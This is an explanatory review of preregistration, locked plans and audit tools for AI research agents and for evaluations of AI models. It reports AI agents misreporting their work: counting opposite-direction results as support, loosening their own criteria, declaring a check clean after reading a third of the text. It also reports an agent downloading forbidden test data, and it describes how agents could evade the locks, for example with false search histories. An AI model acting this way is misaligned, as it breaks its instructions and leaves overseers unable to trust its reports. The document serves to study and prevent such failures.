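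### How CONFIRM gets from a question to a verdict

Wei and colleagues illustrate the plan with the question of whether the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, is smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease. The language model translates this question into a plan that a computer can read.

| Part of the plan | Entry in the Alzheimer's example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Volume of the hippocampus |
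| Comparison | People with dementia and people with normal cognition |
| Predicted direction | Smaller in people with dementia |
| Variables to adjust for | Age, sex, head size, scanning site and scanner |
| Data | One group of participants for the main test, and another for replication |
| Number of tests | One |

The software compares the plan with a schema, which lists the fields every plan must contain and the format of each. This check catches missing entries but not poorly chosen ones. The software then calculates a hash of the plan, a short code that identifies its exact contents, and locks the file. No program reads the outcome data until these steps are complete.

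Fixed scripts fit the models and save the results. The language model receives the results only to write a summary, and another program removes any number in the summary that doesn't match the saved results. Five rules, which Wei and colleagues call gates, then determine the verdict.

| Gate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Search history | The result stays significant after correction for every test tried |
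| Confounds | The analysis adjusts for any recorded difference in site, scanner or software that goes along with the predictor |
| Power | The design has at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect |
| Stability | At least 60% of alternative analyses agree |
| Replication | The effect has the same direction, with p below 0.05, in every replication dataset |

To account for the search history, the software corrects for the largest of three numbers: the tests declared in the plan, the tests recorded in the agent's log and the tests the scripts ran. If an agent declares one test but its log shows 20, the software corrects for 20. The default effect for the power gate is a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which takes about 175 people in each group to detect. The stability gate normally uses 24 analyses, which cover every combination of four choices: whether to adjust for head size,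 whether to adjust for site, which of three ways to treat outliers, and whether to use an ordinary or a robust model. At least 15 of the analyses have to agree.

Researchers can choose a laxer standard if they do so before seeing the results. "Screen" requires only the gates for search history and confounds, "Replicate" adds replication, and "Full" requires all five gates.

Wei and colleagues give no verdict on the Alzheimer's plan, but they report that CONFIRM withheld another claim, that among people with normal cognition, older people have larger ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain). The plan for testing this claim adjusted for sex, head size and site, but not for which of four software versions had processed each scan. The version was correlated with the participant's age, so software changes could have produced part of the apparent effect.

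The language model then proposed three new plans, all adjusting for the software version. The first also restricted the sample to people aged 65 or over, and CONFIRM rejected it without running it because that subgroup wasn't on the permitted list. The second also tested a pattern across six brain regions, and the third made no other change. The second and third plans passed every gate, and data from participants the search hadn't used supported them again.

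### What a hash proves

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file. The common SHA-256 method always produces 64 characters, however long the file is. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to write a different plan with the same hash. A reviewer who receives the hash in March and the plan in December can recalculate the hash to check whether any character has changed. The researchers can keep the plan private in the meantime, because the hash doesn't reveal the text.

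A hash doesn't show when somebody wrote the plan. An agent could finish its analysis, write a plan to fit the results and then hash it. To prove the date, the researchers have to send the hash to a third party they don't control, such as a public registry.

Many systems rely on git, a program that stores successive versions of files. Each saved version, or commit, contains the hash of the previous one, so altering an old commit changes every hash after it. But the date on a commit comes from the clock of the computer that made it, which the owner can set to any date. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (Zhou and Yu, 2026) describes a project whose reviewers wouldn't certify its starting date because one of its git labels stored no creation time. They accepted a date only after two more rounds of repairs.

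CONFIRM can also audit a study that another agent has finished, but it then depends on a timestamp to show that the plan came first. Even a reliable timestamp doesn't show that the agent hadn't already seen the data, so a reviewer needs the access records too.

### What the tests of CONFIRM measured

Wei and colleagues tested CONFIRM on claims from the brain-imaging literature and on 150 deliberately flawed claims that it should always withhold. In 42 of the flawed claims, the two groups came disproportionately from different scanning sites. Another 42 were based on a significant result from many uncorrected tests, 42 used shuffled diagnoses, 21 had too few participants, and 3 failed to replicate. The table compares CONFIRM with other ways of deciding what to report.

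| Method | Accepted of 150 flawed claims | Accepted of 15 claims the literature doesn't support | Accepted of 31 claims it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 in every dataset | 28% | 13% | 52% |
| One language model as judge | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Panel of three language-model reviewers | 23% | 13% | 48% |
| Fixed rules adapted from another system | 38% | 40% | 65% |
| CONFIRM at the Full standard | 0% | 13% | 48% |
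| CONFIRM at the Replicate standard | 1% | 13% | 48% |
| CONFIRM at the Screen standard | 3% | 40% | 61% |

CONFIRM was much better at rejecting the flawed claims, as expected, since its gates check for those flaws. On the claims from the literature, the Full standard did no better than the simple rule in the top row, which also requires the effect to go in the predicted direction. Each accepted two of the 15 unsupported claims, and the simple rule accepted one more supported claim than the Full standard.

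Nearly all the flawed claims that the simple rule accepted had the scanning-site problem. Without its confounds gate, CONFIRM would have accepted 24% of the flawed claims. Removing the correction for multiple tests made no difference, presumably because other gates caught the same claims. The language models accepted most of the claims with a site problem even though the evidence they received showed it, which is a good reason to let code apply the rule.

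Every method was applied to the same frozen plans, so the differences between methods come from their rules for accepting a result and don't measure the effect of locking the plan.

CONFIRM also ran 289 plans of its own and confirmed 74. Wei and colleagues tested 65 of those on new data, and 41 (63%) replicated, compared with 22 of 144 withheld claims (15%). The verdicts therefore give some indication of which findings will hold up. Just 16 of the 65 passed all five gates again, but another 22 failed only the power gate.

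### Seals that researchers rarely used

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a similar platform that appeared in August 2026. Before an analysis, a "commitment card" fixes the question, the permitted alternatives and the criteria for success and failure, and the software seals the card with a hash. Afterwards, a "claim card" records the conclusion and the checks it passed or failed.

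Only one of the six cases that Chen and colleagues list ran under a sealed card from start to finish. It was a demonstration on public data about working memory, and it involved no AI model. AI agents ran the other five. In three of those, scientists had written their hypotheses in their own protocols, and in the other two, the agents explored first and froze plans for later tests. The platform therefore has no published example of an AI agent working under the full seal. Chen and colleagues disclose this. According to the record of a schizophrenia study, the software found no commitment card from before the analysis.

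The schizophrenia study also shows how little a written hypothesis can restrict an agent. The scientists had predicted that patients would differ from other people more in the connections between brain networks than in those within them. After a server fault, a general-purpose agent took over and counted every significant result as support, including results in the opposite direction, so almost all the comparisons appeared to support the hypothesis. The platform's automated review missed the mistake, and a person found it by reading the code and outputs. With the correct rule, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis. Locking the scoring code would have exposed the substitution, but it would also have preserved the mistake if the locked code had contained it.

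*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, July 2026) used a simpler mechanism. The study investigated whether one AI model could improve software tests written by another. A program inserted small bugs into working code and counted how many the tests caught. The command that started each run worked only if the protocol file matched the committed version exactly, so even an extra space would have stopped the run.

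Otterson could still change the protocol, but only by making a new commit. Every deviation went into a file that allowed additions but no edits. One run failed repeatedly, and before the fifth attempt Otterson committed to recording the result as missing if it failed again. It failed again, and the paper reports 14 results instead of 15. For a second experiment, Otterson published the protocol online before writing the software to run it. A public protocol is better evidence of the date than a private commit.

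### Locks and instructions

A simpler approach is to tell the agent to preregister. *Introducing Science Superpowers* announces a free set of 15 "skills", or instruction files, from K-Dense, a company that develops AI tools for scientists. The skills tell the agent to write down its hypotheses, exact analysis, predicted direction and decision rule, and commit them to git before it looks at any outcome. They also tell it to wait for the user to approve a precise question before it loads the data, and to label as exploratory anything it didn't register.

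These are good instructions, and they require the decision rule that was missing from the prompt in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiments. K-Dense calls them mandatory, but the announcement describes nothing that would stop an agent from reading the data before committing its plan, and the commit would look the same. Agents sometimes abandon their own rules. Claude Code openly loosened its criteria in three runs, though it had also been prompted to look for support.

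None of the developers of these systems reports a controlled test of whether locking a plan, or telling an agent to write one, reduces false findings. K-Dense reports no test at all. Zhou and Yu had no control group, and every run in Otterson's study was subject to the lock. Chen and colleagues looked at two sessions in which the same agent worked without Brain Researcher, and neither produced a frozen follow-up study. But those sessions also differed in their prompts, budgets and amount of human help, and the researchers don't claim that the platform caused the difference in results.

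Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give agents datasets with shuffled outcomes and randomly assign each agent to work without a plan, with instructions to preregister, or with a plan locked before it sees the data. With 200 agents in each group, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop in false findings from 20% to 10%. All 600 runs would cost about $1,000 at the immigration experiment's price per run. Researchers would also need datasets with real effects to see whether locks make agents miss true findings.

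### When a locked plan goes wrong

Locking a plan prevents good changes as well as bad ones. Otterson's protocol needed ten numbered amendments and another for a prompt template. One bug kept the software from collecting newly written tests, so those tests seemed to catch nothing. Otterson spent more on runs invalidated by problems like this than on valid runs.

Rehearsals can reveal many of these problems before the plan is locked. Partway through the study, Otterson built a program that checked each experiment without calling an AI model, and it caught several errors at no cost. An agent with an existing dataset could rehearse on shuffled outcomes.

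But a rehearsal won't reveal every mistake. Otterson's first analysis found a highly significant advantage (p = 9.5 × 10^-66) for pairing models from two different companies. Almost all of that advantage was false, because a limit on reply length had cut off the wordier model. Once Otterson corrected this, the difference was no longer significant. A review of the completed analysis found the fault only after every run had finished. A later review found that the frozen design was also flawed, because each condition had started from a different set of tests. The lock had worked as intended throughout, but fixing the design took a new preregistered experiment.

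A reasonable plan can also give an answer that depends on one arbitrary choice. The schizophrenia study measured brain connectivity in four ways. Every comparison supported the hypothesis with two of the measures, and none did with the other two. An agent that had locked in one measure would have reported a clear yes or a clear no. It could avoid this by planning several analyses, as CONFIRM does. However, CONFIRM's usual 24 alternatives don't vary the connectivity measure, so the plan would have to add that.

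### Amendments and approval

When a locked plan turns out not to work, these systems usually allow amendments and keep a permanent log of them. In Zhou and Yu's system, whoever proposes an amendment must declare whether they have already seen the relevant results. If they have, the team must report the results under both the old rule and the new one. Substantive changes apply only to future events.

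Working under a locked plan can be slow. Zhou and Yu's system governed a study of provincial research funding guidelines, and two of the study's rules conflicted. A scan meant to keep results out of task files blocked a file that was supposed to deliver machine-generated evidence. The team changed the rule, reran all its checks, obtained an outside review and froze everything again. When the same kind of problem returned, the team repeated the procedure. In a separate accident, a request for the help text of two scripts ran the scripts instead, which overwrote an encryption key and made a sealed file permanently unreadable.

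The team followed its rules even when the result was unwelcome. It had sealed a stopping rule in advance, and software applied that rule to documents from years the operators had never read. The result was "no-go", so the team withdrew its main claim and halted the work.

Human approval can make amendments safer, especially if the approver hasn't seen the results. In Brain Researcher, a researcher approves, modifies or rejects each plan before the analysis starts. Zhou and Yu require a log entry, with a reason, whenever a person overrules an automatic block. All eight overrides in an earlier project had complete entries, although a complete entry doesn't show that the decision was right.

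People who see too many false alarms may start approving everything, which would make their approval meaningless. In the funding study, an automatic check for private information and restricted wording blocked all three of the study's runs. Adjudicators classed 234 of the check's hits as false alarms and none as real.

### Exploring without breaking the lock

An agent can still explore if the system keeps exploratory runs separate. When a claim fails in CONFIRM, the verdict stands, and the language model can propose up to five revised plans in each of three rounds. The revisions can't change the question, the predicted direction, the data or the gates, and each one adds to the number of tests the software corrects for.

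Wei and colleagues started this process with 215 withheld claims and found 70 revisions that passed every gate on the data used for the search. Of the revisions they then tested on separate data, only 17% passed. Some may have failed because the new samples were small, but an agent that stopped after the search would have reported many findings that didn't hold up.

The language model received a detailed diagnosis of each failure, which might have helped it learn to get a flawed claim through. Wei and colleagues checked for this by letting the model revise the 150 flawed claims. None of the 10,716 valid revisions it produced passed.

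In a study of an AI model that predicts brain responses to sounds, Brain Researcher's agents also explored first, comparing 15 pairs of sound categories to see how the model's internal representations changed across its layers. A researcher then chose speech and tools, and froze a prediction that their representations would move closer together from early to late layers. On average, they did so in three new sets of recordings from the same four collections. In recordings from four new collections, the prediction held in three, but the overall result was not significant (p = 0.40 after correction).

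### What the lock doesn't cover

An agent can still benefit from what it learned from the data before its plan was locked. In another Brain Researcher study, agents scored 104 methods of predicting cognitive ability from brain scans. The researcher froze one, and it beat a version of a published method in all ten comparisons. But the comparisons used people from the same group as the search, so the frozen method kept whatever advantage the search had given it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and that a model may have read about public datasets in training. The link between Alzheimer's disease and a smaller hippocampus is well known, so an agent that registers it as a prediction is unlikely to be wrong.

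The lock also doesn't cover work done outside the system. An agent with its own copy of the data could try 50 models elsewhere and submit the best one to CONFIRM as a single planned test. CONFIRM withholds claims when the search history is unknown, but it could accept a false history. The completeness of Brain Researcher's records likewise depends on which tools the agent chose to use. Keeping the only copy of the outcome data on a server the agent can't reach would prevent it from testing models elsewhere, but this is difficult with public datasets.

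Finally, an operator can run many locked plans and submit only the one that succeeds. CONFIRM's replication gate makes this harder, because a claim with no real effect would be significant in the predicted direction in two independent groups only about once in 1,600 attempts, assuming two-sided tests and no shared bias. But at $1.68 per run, 1,600 attempts would cost less than $2,700.

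## Preregistering experiments and evaluations of AI models

When researchers study an AI model, the data are the model's answers. Anyone with access can produce them in seconds for a few cents, so there is no outcome file that software could withhold until the researchers lock their plan. The same problem arises when researchers use a model as a measuring instrument, for example by having it label thousands of texts and then running statistics on the labels.

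### Choices that cost cents to change

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about 30 choices, covering every stage of a study, that researchers can revisit after seeing how a model responds.

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Model | Company, version, randomness of the answers, limit on their length |
| Surroundings | Memory, tools, number of agents and their roles |
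| Prompt | Wording, order of instructions, worked examples |
| Design | Tasks, test items, number of answers per condition |
| Processing | How to read unclear answers; whether to retry, drop or count refusals |
| Analysis | Outcome measure, method of averaging, statistical test, outliers |
| Reporting | Which models, prompts and pilot runs to mention |

Psychologists have similar freedom, but they have to recruit more participants to try new wording. Someone experimenting on a model can try fifty wordings in a morning and report only one of them.

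Vaccaro ran a simulation on anchoring, the tendency of people to let an arbitrary number influence their estimates. It covered 2,430 specifications, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the arbitrary number and the true answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. On the scale used, 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could therefore report that models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they do the reverse.

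That range probably exaggerates how far a careful researcher could shift the result without drawing objections, because few reviewers would accept a study of anchoring that asked a single question. Averaging over the five questions would leave 486 specifications with less extreme results, which is still plenty to choose from. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether models anchor.

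### When the model is the measuring instrument

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels produced by models lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, using 18 models and at least five prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one reached using human labels. The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%.

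These percentages average two error rates: how often the model's labels show a significant difference when the human labels show none, and how often they miss or reverse a difference that the human labels show. A method that always reported "no difference" would score 50%, and the smallest models did no better. Some of the errors are less serious than they sound. Error rates approached 70% when the p-value was near 0.05, where a tiny change in the labels can move it from 0.04 to 0.06 without much changing the evidence. The models were of the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may label more accurately.

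Baumann and colleagues found that a researcher with at least 90 combinations of model and prompt to try could deliberately produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no difference existed. The researcher could also hide 98.1% of the real differences and reverse 68.3% of them.

They recommend preregistering the model and prompt, which would stop this kind of search. It wouldn't lower the 31% error rate, because that is the average for a combination chosen without regard to the result. If a model systematically mislabels texts from one party, it will give the wrong answer even if the researcher commits to it in advance. A plan therefore also needs a check against human labels. In the same study, 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, though such small samples miss many real differences.

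### What a timestamp leaves open

In Vaccaro's proposed template, researchers specify the exact model version, all settings, the full text of every prompt, the rules for handling refusals and unreadable answers, and a decision rule. If a second model will score the answers, they also specify its version and prompt. Researchers who intend to test several models or prompts must list them all beforehand and report every result. They can adapt the design along the way if the plan contains the rule for doing so, such as switching to harder items if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

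None of this shows that the researchers hadn't already run the experiment. In a study of people, a researcher who looks at pilot data before registering still has to recruit new participants, whose answers will vary, so a fluke in the pilot will often disappear. A model with its randomness turned down gives nearly the same answers to the same prompts every time. A researcher could find a fluke, register it as a prediction and confirm it by rerunning the experiment, and the registration's timestamp would still be genuine.

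Vaccaro's template deals with this by asking for a record of pilot runs, including how many prompts the researchers tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. The researchers must also attest that data collection hasn't begun. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts and disclosed it has done nothing wrong, and readers can discount the result accordingly. But Vaccaro acknowledges that the record depends on honesty. The company hosting a model could check the record against its usage records, but nobody could do that for a model that researchers had downloaded and run themselves.

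Some economists doubt that preregistering experiments on AI models is worthwhile. Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that the benefit is hard to see when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make it easier to search for a desired result, so a plan is more necessary, and notes that researchers now register meta-analyses even though these are easy to rerun. Registered meta-analyses often depart from their plans, however, which weakens this precedent. Vaccaro also cites van den Akker and colleagues as evidence that preregistered studies report fewer positive results, but their matched comparison did not find this.

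Horton and colleagues have a point about replication, since a sceptical reader can rerun a one-dollar experiment with different prompts. But few reviewers will do so, and the researchers who ran it already know which prompts they tried.

### Waiting for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes preregistering experiments for a model that has not yet been released. Researchers develop their prompts and settings freely on current models. They then register the final version, along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. The timestamp then shows that the researchers fixed the prompts before anyone outside the company building that model could have tested them on it.

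The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to apply, or researchers could skip an inconvenient model. For their own study, Thomas and colleagues accepted general-purpose conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and excluded small and specialised versions. The plan should also set a limit on unusable answers. If a model exceeds it, the researchers abandon that model and wait for the next one.

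They tested the idea on two tasks with no true effect. In the first, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by AI. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The imagined researcher wants to show that people ate less on the second day, although nothing happened in between.

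Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations, which differed in the prompt, the settings and whether the model saw one item at a time or ten. They ran them on 20 models. Let H(m, c) be 1 if configuration c gives a false result on model m, and 0 if it doesn't. The mitigation rate is the share of false results that disappear on the next model:

mitigation rate = (number of pairs with H(m, c) = 1 and H(next model, c) = 0) ÷ (number of pairs with H(m, c) = 1 and a next model to test)

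| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in 50% of pairs |
| What counts as a false result | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| False results | 23 | 44 |
| Blocked by waiting for the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Share of all usable combinations that gave a false result | 12% | 24% |
| Models on which at least one configuration gave a false result | 12 of 19 | 15 of 18 |

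The last two rows come from counting the individual results that Thomas and colleagues published, and they change how one should read the headline figures. In the food diaries, 27% of false results carried over to the next model, hardly more than the 24% of all combinations that gave a false result. A false result on one model was therefore almost no help in predicting the next model's result. Most of these false results were probably due to chance. The threshold was low enough for that, since a fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. A one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%, and only two of the 184 results reached it.

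Errors persisted more often in the peer reviews, where 26% of false results carried over, compared with 12% overall. Some configurations seem to mislead particular models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 11 to 13 of the 100 human reviews as AI-written when given ten at a time, but none when given one at a time.

The protocol is useful even against chance results, because it stops researchers from picking the lucky ones. A researcher free to choose among the 11 configurations could have found a false result in the food diaries on 15 of 18 models. If they had instead committed to a configuration that produced a false result on the current model, they would have found one again 27% of the time.

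Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Seven combinations of task and configuration had given false results on the model before it, and six of them failed on Grok. With only seven cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

Grok also gave false results in four combinations that had been harmless on the previous model. A researcher who had waited without committing to a configuration could have reported any of the four. Four of the six models released after registration still allowed at least one false result.

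Researchers can try to game the protocol. They might register the configuration that had worked most strongly or most often so far, but the protocol still blocked at least 60% of false results. If they accepted models from only one company, it blocked at least 50%, though some of those samples were very small. They could also file all 11 configurations privately and reveal only the one that worked, which is the same problem as with the twenty honest agents. AsPredicted blocks nearly identical plans, but an agent could probably reword them.

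Waiting for the next model would have added a modest delay, with a median of about ten days for someone registering on a random day during the study period. In a simulation that added real differences to the food diaries, testing the next model detected them about as reliably as testing the same model again.

The protocol works for researchers who use a model to study something else, because they can use any good model, but not for those who need to know what a particular existing model can do, because they can't learn that by testing its successor.

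### Evaluations of one particular model

Companies and governments evaluate specific models to decide whether they are safe to release or good enough to buy. Developers often run these tests themselves. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) points out that developers can make a system look better by reporting only favourable benchmarks, comparisons or metrics. Published reports on leading models give little explanation of how the company chose its benchmarks or whether it ran others. PREP-Eval is a step-by-step protocol in which evaluators set their goals, design the test, write a project plan and then register all of it. They can revise the plan later but must document and justify the changes.

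A preregistered plan is useful only if readers can compare it with the report. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt or sampling settings. Their reporting framework includes preregistration of the design, but the online tool relies on separate registries for commitments made before a run.

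Governments have begun to recommend preregistration. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The glossary in its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations. Under this practice, evaluators write, review and approve both the experiments and a draft report of the results before they start setting up the model for testing.

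Registering a plan before getting access to a model gives an outside evaluator much of the same safeguard as waiting for the next model. Although the model already exists, the evaluator can't have tried the plan on it. Both sides can also easily document the date on which the developer granted access. The developer's own staff can't use this safeguard, because they have had the model since training.

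They can use unseen questions instead of an unseen model. The Network recommends splitting the test items into a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final measurement. If the developer wrote the questions, someone else would have to hold the final set for this to convince an outsider.

### A worked example

Suppose a government institute will receive a new model two weeks before its release. The developer has promised extra safeguards if the model can complete at least 20% of a set of difficult hacking tasks. The institute has 400 such tasks and sets aside 100 at random for the final test. It could file the following plan before it gets access.

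| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact identifier and host, highest reasoning setting, safeguards off. If the developer changes the model during the test, the institute starts again and reports both versions. |
| Effort spent drawing out the ability | Seven working days on the other 300 tasks, comparing six listed combinations of prompt and tools. The one that solves the most tasks goes into the final test. |
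| Number of attempts | Five per task, each with a two-hour limit |
| Scoring | A task is solved if any attempt retrieves a secret code from the target computer. Two people read all the successes and 50 random failures. Attempts that cheated count as failures. |
| Exclusions | One rerun after a server fault. Tasks with broken software are dropped, and the report gives the result with and without them. Refusals count as failures, but if they exceed 5% of attempts the result is inconclusive. |
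| Threshold | 13 or fewer of 100 solved: below 20%. 28 or more: above 20%. Anything between is inconclusive, and the extra safeguards apply. |

The usual incentive is reversed here, because the developer would like the model to fail. A tester can produce a failure without manipulating the statistics, by writing a poor prompt or withholding a useful tool. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better prompts and tools improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The entry on effort is therefore probably the most important in the plan. It sets a minimum amount of work and requires the final test to use the strongest combination of prompts and tools.

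The number of attempts matters almost as much. If a model has a 10% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt, it would solve about 10% of tasks with one attempt and 41% with five. An evaluator who could choose the number of attempts afterwards could therefore place this model above or below the 20% threshold. Five attempts make sense here because a real attacker could also try again.

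The cutoffs of 13 and 28 come from the binomial distribution. A model with a true success rate of 20% on such tasks would solve 13 or fewer out of 100 less than 5% of the time, so it would rarely avoid the safeguards by luck. A model with a true rate of 10% would be cleared 88% of the time. If the institute ran the final test under five different setups and reported the lowest score, the chance of wrongly clearing the 20% model could rise as high as 21%.

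The two readers have to check some failures because checking only the successes could never raise the score. An attempt might have failed only because a server never started. The Network's guide also recommends reading transcripts of failed runs.

Even with a plan this specific, the institute would underestimate the model if it stopped tuning on the seventh day while the model was still improving quickly. It could use Vaccaro's staged designs and commit in advance to three more days of tuning if the score had risen by more than five points over the last two days. To keep the tasks out of future training data, it could also publish only a hash of the plan at first and release the text later.

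### Two evaluations with rules on record

The Network's guide contains no example of a plan filed by a member institute, but some researchers have registered studies of this kind. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations of AI, has a plan on the Open Science Framework and lists the study's deviations from it. According to the paper, the plan was timestamped before the manuscript went online, but this doesn't by itself show that the plan came before the results.

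Bronder (2026) left a fuller record in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*. The evaluation had the model GLM-5.2 play a text adventure with a limited number of moves. The model could end the game by declaring its quest complete, unreachable or incomplete. The software ended the game automatically when a player completed the quest, so any declaration of "complete" was false.

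Bronder saved the decision rules in a git repository before reading the results, and each run's log recorded which version of the code it had used. For one series, the rules were saved 18 seconds before the run began. Bronder discloses that the first set of rules dates from the middle of its run, and that another run started with code changes that had not been saved to the repository. No outside registry held any of the plans, so the evidence for the dates comes mainly from Bronder's own files.

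The results show how much a scoring rule can change what an evaluation seems to reveal about a model. In the first series, the model could choose only between "complete" and "unreachable", and it made one of those claims in 38 of 40 games. When Bronder added "incomplete" and replayed the same four worlds, the model made one of the original two claims in 7 of 40. The two series ran at different times, so the new option may not explain the whole change. Results also varied between identical games. In one world, ten repetitions ended in five claims of "complete", four of "unreachable" and one exhausted budget.

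In another test, Bronder added one sentence explaining how to win. False verdicts fell from 18 of 59 games to 0 of 58. But the model also ended far fewer games with a verdict. Counting only those games, false verdicts fell from 18 of 43 to 0 of 10. Both comparisons are defensible, so an evaluator who hadn't chosen the denominator beforehand could report whichever looked better.

Bronder had also predicted that a heroic narrator would draw out more unsupported claims than a plain one, and that a matter-of-fact work log would draw out the fewest. Unsupported claims appeared in 19 of 60 games with the heroic voice, 19 with the work log, and 9 with no special voice. Bronder reports that the prediction failed and treats the unexpected gap between any voice and none as a hypothesis for the next study.

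An AI model, Claude Fable 5, led the analysis. Before the final series, a second copy of the model audited this work and found that the first copy had declared the control condition clean after reading only about the first third of the narration. The rules for that series weren't yet final, so Bronder could correct the claim and repair the faulty check before any of the games ran. Two copies of one model may miss the same errors, so Bronder also had another company's model recheck two of the main analyses.

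## Detecting selection that a paper does not disclose

The second copy of Claude Fable 5 caught the first copy's mistake because it could check the narration against the games. Most reviewers have much less evidence. Some see only the paper, others also get the logs and code, and a few have the data or can rerun the agent.

### With only the paper

In the immigration experiment and its three companion experiments, reviewers saw a short summary of each agent's chosen analysis. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the summaries, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of the ones they saw. The pass rates didn't differ significantly between agents with opposing beliefs, so a reader couldn't have used the quality of the analyses to decide which side to trust.

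Miao and colleagues asked reviewers only whether the analysis had a serious methodological error, and told them that choosing a different measure, sample or model was not a mistake. These figures therefore don't mean that the reviewers looked for selection and missed it. Another AI agent had also checked each analysis beforehand and corrected its statistical inference where necessary. The pass rates show that an agent can select a result to suit its beliefs and still produce an analysis with no obvious fault.

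The reviewers' judgements were also noisy. The AI reviewer and the human majority agreed on 28 of 40 analyses (70%). Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of analyses at random would agree about as often. Agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect) on the measure Miao and colleagues prefer, which is less sensitive to high pass rates. Pairs of human reviewers agreed less on the same measure (0.30).

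Looking for selection doesn't help much if the paper is the only evidence. Luo and colleagues built a language-model classifier to detect four faults in papers written by agents, including reporting whichever result scored best on the test data. From the paper alone, it flagged 32% of the projects with this fault and 25% of those without it. A better model might detect more hints, but a paper with one good score can look the same whether the agent ran one experiment or fifty.

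### With the logs and code

Luo and colleagues then gave the classifier the trace logs and code as well. For each fault, they had assembled 200 projects from Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, half with the fault and half without. Where a fault was rare, they added it by hand and edited the logs to match. The classifier ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its prompt described what to look for.

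| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faulty projects caught, with logs and code | Sound projects flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

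Guessing would be 50% accurate. With the logs and code, the classifier caught 67% of selected results, up from 32%, and the false-alarm rate barely changed. Even with this extra evidence, selection was the hardest of the four faults to detect.

These accuracy figures come from a collection in which half the projects had the fault. If 20 of every 100 papers reported a selected result, the classifier would catch about 13 of them and wrongly flag about 22 of the other 80. Only 38% of its flags would be right. The next table repeats the calculation for other rates.

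| Papers with a selected result | Flags that are right | Unflagged papers that still have a selected result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 38% | 10% |
| 50 of 100 | 71% | 31% |
| 80 of 100 | 91% | 64% |

When selection is uncommon, a flag is a reason to read the log more closely, but not to reject the paper. When selection is common, as it may be in systems that rank experiments by test score, the greater danger is trusting a paper because the classifier didn't flag it.

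Newer models do much better on a related task. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe a research agent that saves every query, result and version of its code in an organised record. They took 50 claims from the agent's report on classifying variable stars, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked an auditor running GPT-5.6-Sol to find the false ones. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right. The auditor scored 0.965 out of 1 with the record and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67.

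A selected result can match the log perfectly, unlike an altered number. The closest case to selection in this experiment involved a different agent, which had warned in its report that it used the same data to choose a model and to measure the final score. Queen and colleagues deleted the warning, and none of the three auditors noticed. The evidence was still in the agent's files, but scattered across separate experiments.

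Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors that the team had inserted into a paper written by an agent. The four who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 inserted errors. The four who also had the full record and an AI auditor to question found an average of 3.5. With so few people, the size of the difference is uncertain, and the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the record from that of the auditor.

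The AI auditor also found that an agent working on protein prediction had downloaded the test data, despite instructions to avoid it. Because the record showed which round this happened in, the team could restore an earlier version and rerun the later work with tighter controls.

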